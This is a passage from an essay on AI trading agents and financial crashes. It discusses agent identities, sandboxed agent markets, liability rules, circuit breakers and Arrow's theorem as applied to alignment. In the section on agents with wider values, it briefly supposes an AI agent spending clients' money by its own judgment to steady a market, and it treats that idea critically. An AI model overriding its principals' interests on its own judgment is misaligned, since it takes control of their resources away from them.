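Other proposals would give people better information. The article on Schneier's website suggests that AI companies could test how their models behave with other companies' models and publish the results, and it proposes a universal system of identities for agents. Reid and colleagues compare such a system with Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure website connections. No equivalent exists for agents, and it would be hard to tell everyone that an agent's credential was no longer valid. Identities would let an operator stop one principal's agents without stopping everyone else's, though they would not prevent a crash.

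### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest containing a crash among agents by having them trade in a partly closed market, which they call a sandbox. Permeability is their term for how easily events inside and outside the sandbox affect each other. The sandbox might have its own currency, and people could supervise the exchange of that currency for ordinary money.

Suppose agents hold 50 million credits worth $1 each, and their owners can convert up to $1 million worth a day. If a malfunction halves the credits' value overnight, the limit keeps the agents from suddenly spending the remaining $25 million in ordinary markets. But the owners have still lost $25 million, and converting the rest would take 25 days. Owners who foresee that delay have a reason to convert at the first sign of trouble, so the limit could produce its own magnet effect.

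A complete seal would prevent this, but Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would make the market useless, because agents have to buy things for people. They also point out that no single actor controls how permeable a market is. If nine platforms keep their agents' money separate and a tenth lets agents spend it anywhere, customers have a reason to choose the tenth. Sealed markets look more practical for testing agents before they start high-risk work, another use Tomašev and colleagues suggest.

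### Who answers for harm that nobody intended

Prosecutors in a spoofing case, such as Sarao's, must show what the trader intended. But the Market Access Rule does not depend on intent, so the SEC could penalise Knight for inadequate controls alone.

The fund that sold E-minis in 2010 and the high-frequency traders that resold its contracts fit neither description. A court might reasonably have found none of them guilty.

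For such events, markets rely partly on rules that divide the losses without blaming anyone, such as the 60% cutoff for cancelling trades in 2010 and clearing houses' arrangements for a member's default. These rules can be crude, but markets can apply them without first working out the cause.

Lawmakers could extend both approaches to AI agents. Whoever connects an agent to a payment system could have a duty to set reasonable limits on the agent, even if they meant no harm. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, but they recognise that some harmful outcomes have no single point of failure. For those outcomes, a platform could collect deposits from its users and announce in advance how it would divide a loss, but nobody is in a position to collect such deposits on the open internet.

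### Whether agents with wider values would have stayed

Firms that stopped bidding in 2010 protected their owners and made the crash worse. This might suggest that obedience was the problem, and that AI agents should care about the market, or people in general, as well as their principals.

Suppose $60 million of buying would stop a fall in prices, and each of 20 firms can buy $5 million. If 12 firms stay in the market and buy, prices recover and all 12 profit. If only six stay, they spend $30 million, prices keep falling, and they lose money without helping anyone. An agent trading for one of these firms would still have to guess what the other 19 would do, even if it cared about every investor. If it expected only five of them to stay, it would have no good reason to join them.

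An agent that buys to stop a market fall would have to know whether the fall was justified. Buying during the Flash Crash would have steadied prices that soon recovered, but buying at the first trading halt of March 2020 would have spent clients' savings on shares that went on falling for good reasons. Agents built on the same model would probably judge the situation the same way, so they might all make the same mistake with their clients' money.

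A venue's rules can remove much of the guesswork. During a pause like the E-mini's, all 20 firms can place bids before anyone sells to them, and each firm only has to want the shares at the auction price. Requiring firms to stay in the market is less reliable, because they can comply without offering a realistic price, as some market makers did in 2010 with one-cent stub quotes.

Better instructions could also have helped, at least with the fund's program, which could have sold more slowly, as the fund had done before. One approach to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, is to build agents whose central aim is to follow instructions as the principal meant them. Such an agent checks with the principal before it does anything drastic and stops when told to. The approach has practical advantages. People want to buy agents that serve them, nobody has to settle what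 is good for humanity first, and the principal can correct misunderstandings along the way.

A general AI agent selling for the fund might have asked its staff at 2:40 p.m. whether they wanted to keep selling at any price, and they would have had time to answer. But if a market maker's agent had asked whether to withdraw its bids, the sensible answer would have been yes. Following instructions well can prevent one principal's mistake and still leave a conflict between principals unresolved. Checking with a human can even make matters worse when everyone does it at once, as happened on 6 May when many firms' systems paused for a human decision.

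### Whose interests a halt protects

An agent with wider values also needs a way to weigh one person's interests against another's. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that no AI system can simply act in humanity's best interests, because those interests conflict. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's preferences into a collective ranking can be consistent and meet a few reasonable conditions without letting one person dictate the ranking.

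A hypothetical vote on how to handle a crash shows the difficulty.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who sold at very low prices | Cancel the trades | Halt the market | Let the trades stand |
| Market makers | Halt the market | Let the trades stand | Cancel the trades |
| Bargain hunters | Let the trades stand | Cancel the trades | Halt the market |

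If each group has one vote, cancelling the trades beats halting, halting beats letting the trades stand, and letting them stand beats cancelling, each by two to one. A majority therefore prefers a different option whichever one an agent picks.

Sornette and colleagues think societies could live with such conflicts because institutions were slow and only loosely connected. Advanced AI could remove that slack by speeding up decisions and connecting systems more closely. Circuit breakers restore a little of it by pausing trading.

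They accept that people share at least the aim of human survival, but describe it as a limit that rules out some outcomes without ranking the rest. A trading halt works similarly. It rules out a 7% fall in US shares without a pause, but leaves buyers and sellers to find the right price.

Setting the threshold for a trading halt at 7% is still a value judgement. A lower threshold better protects investors whose stop-loss orders would otherwise sell at a bad moment, but does more harm to those who need to raise cash that day. The US exchanges published their proposed thresholds, and critics could object before the SEC approved them. An AI agent that weighed the same interests itself would make that judgement in private, and another firm's agent might make it differently.
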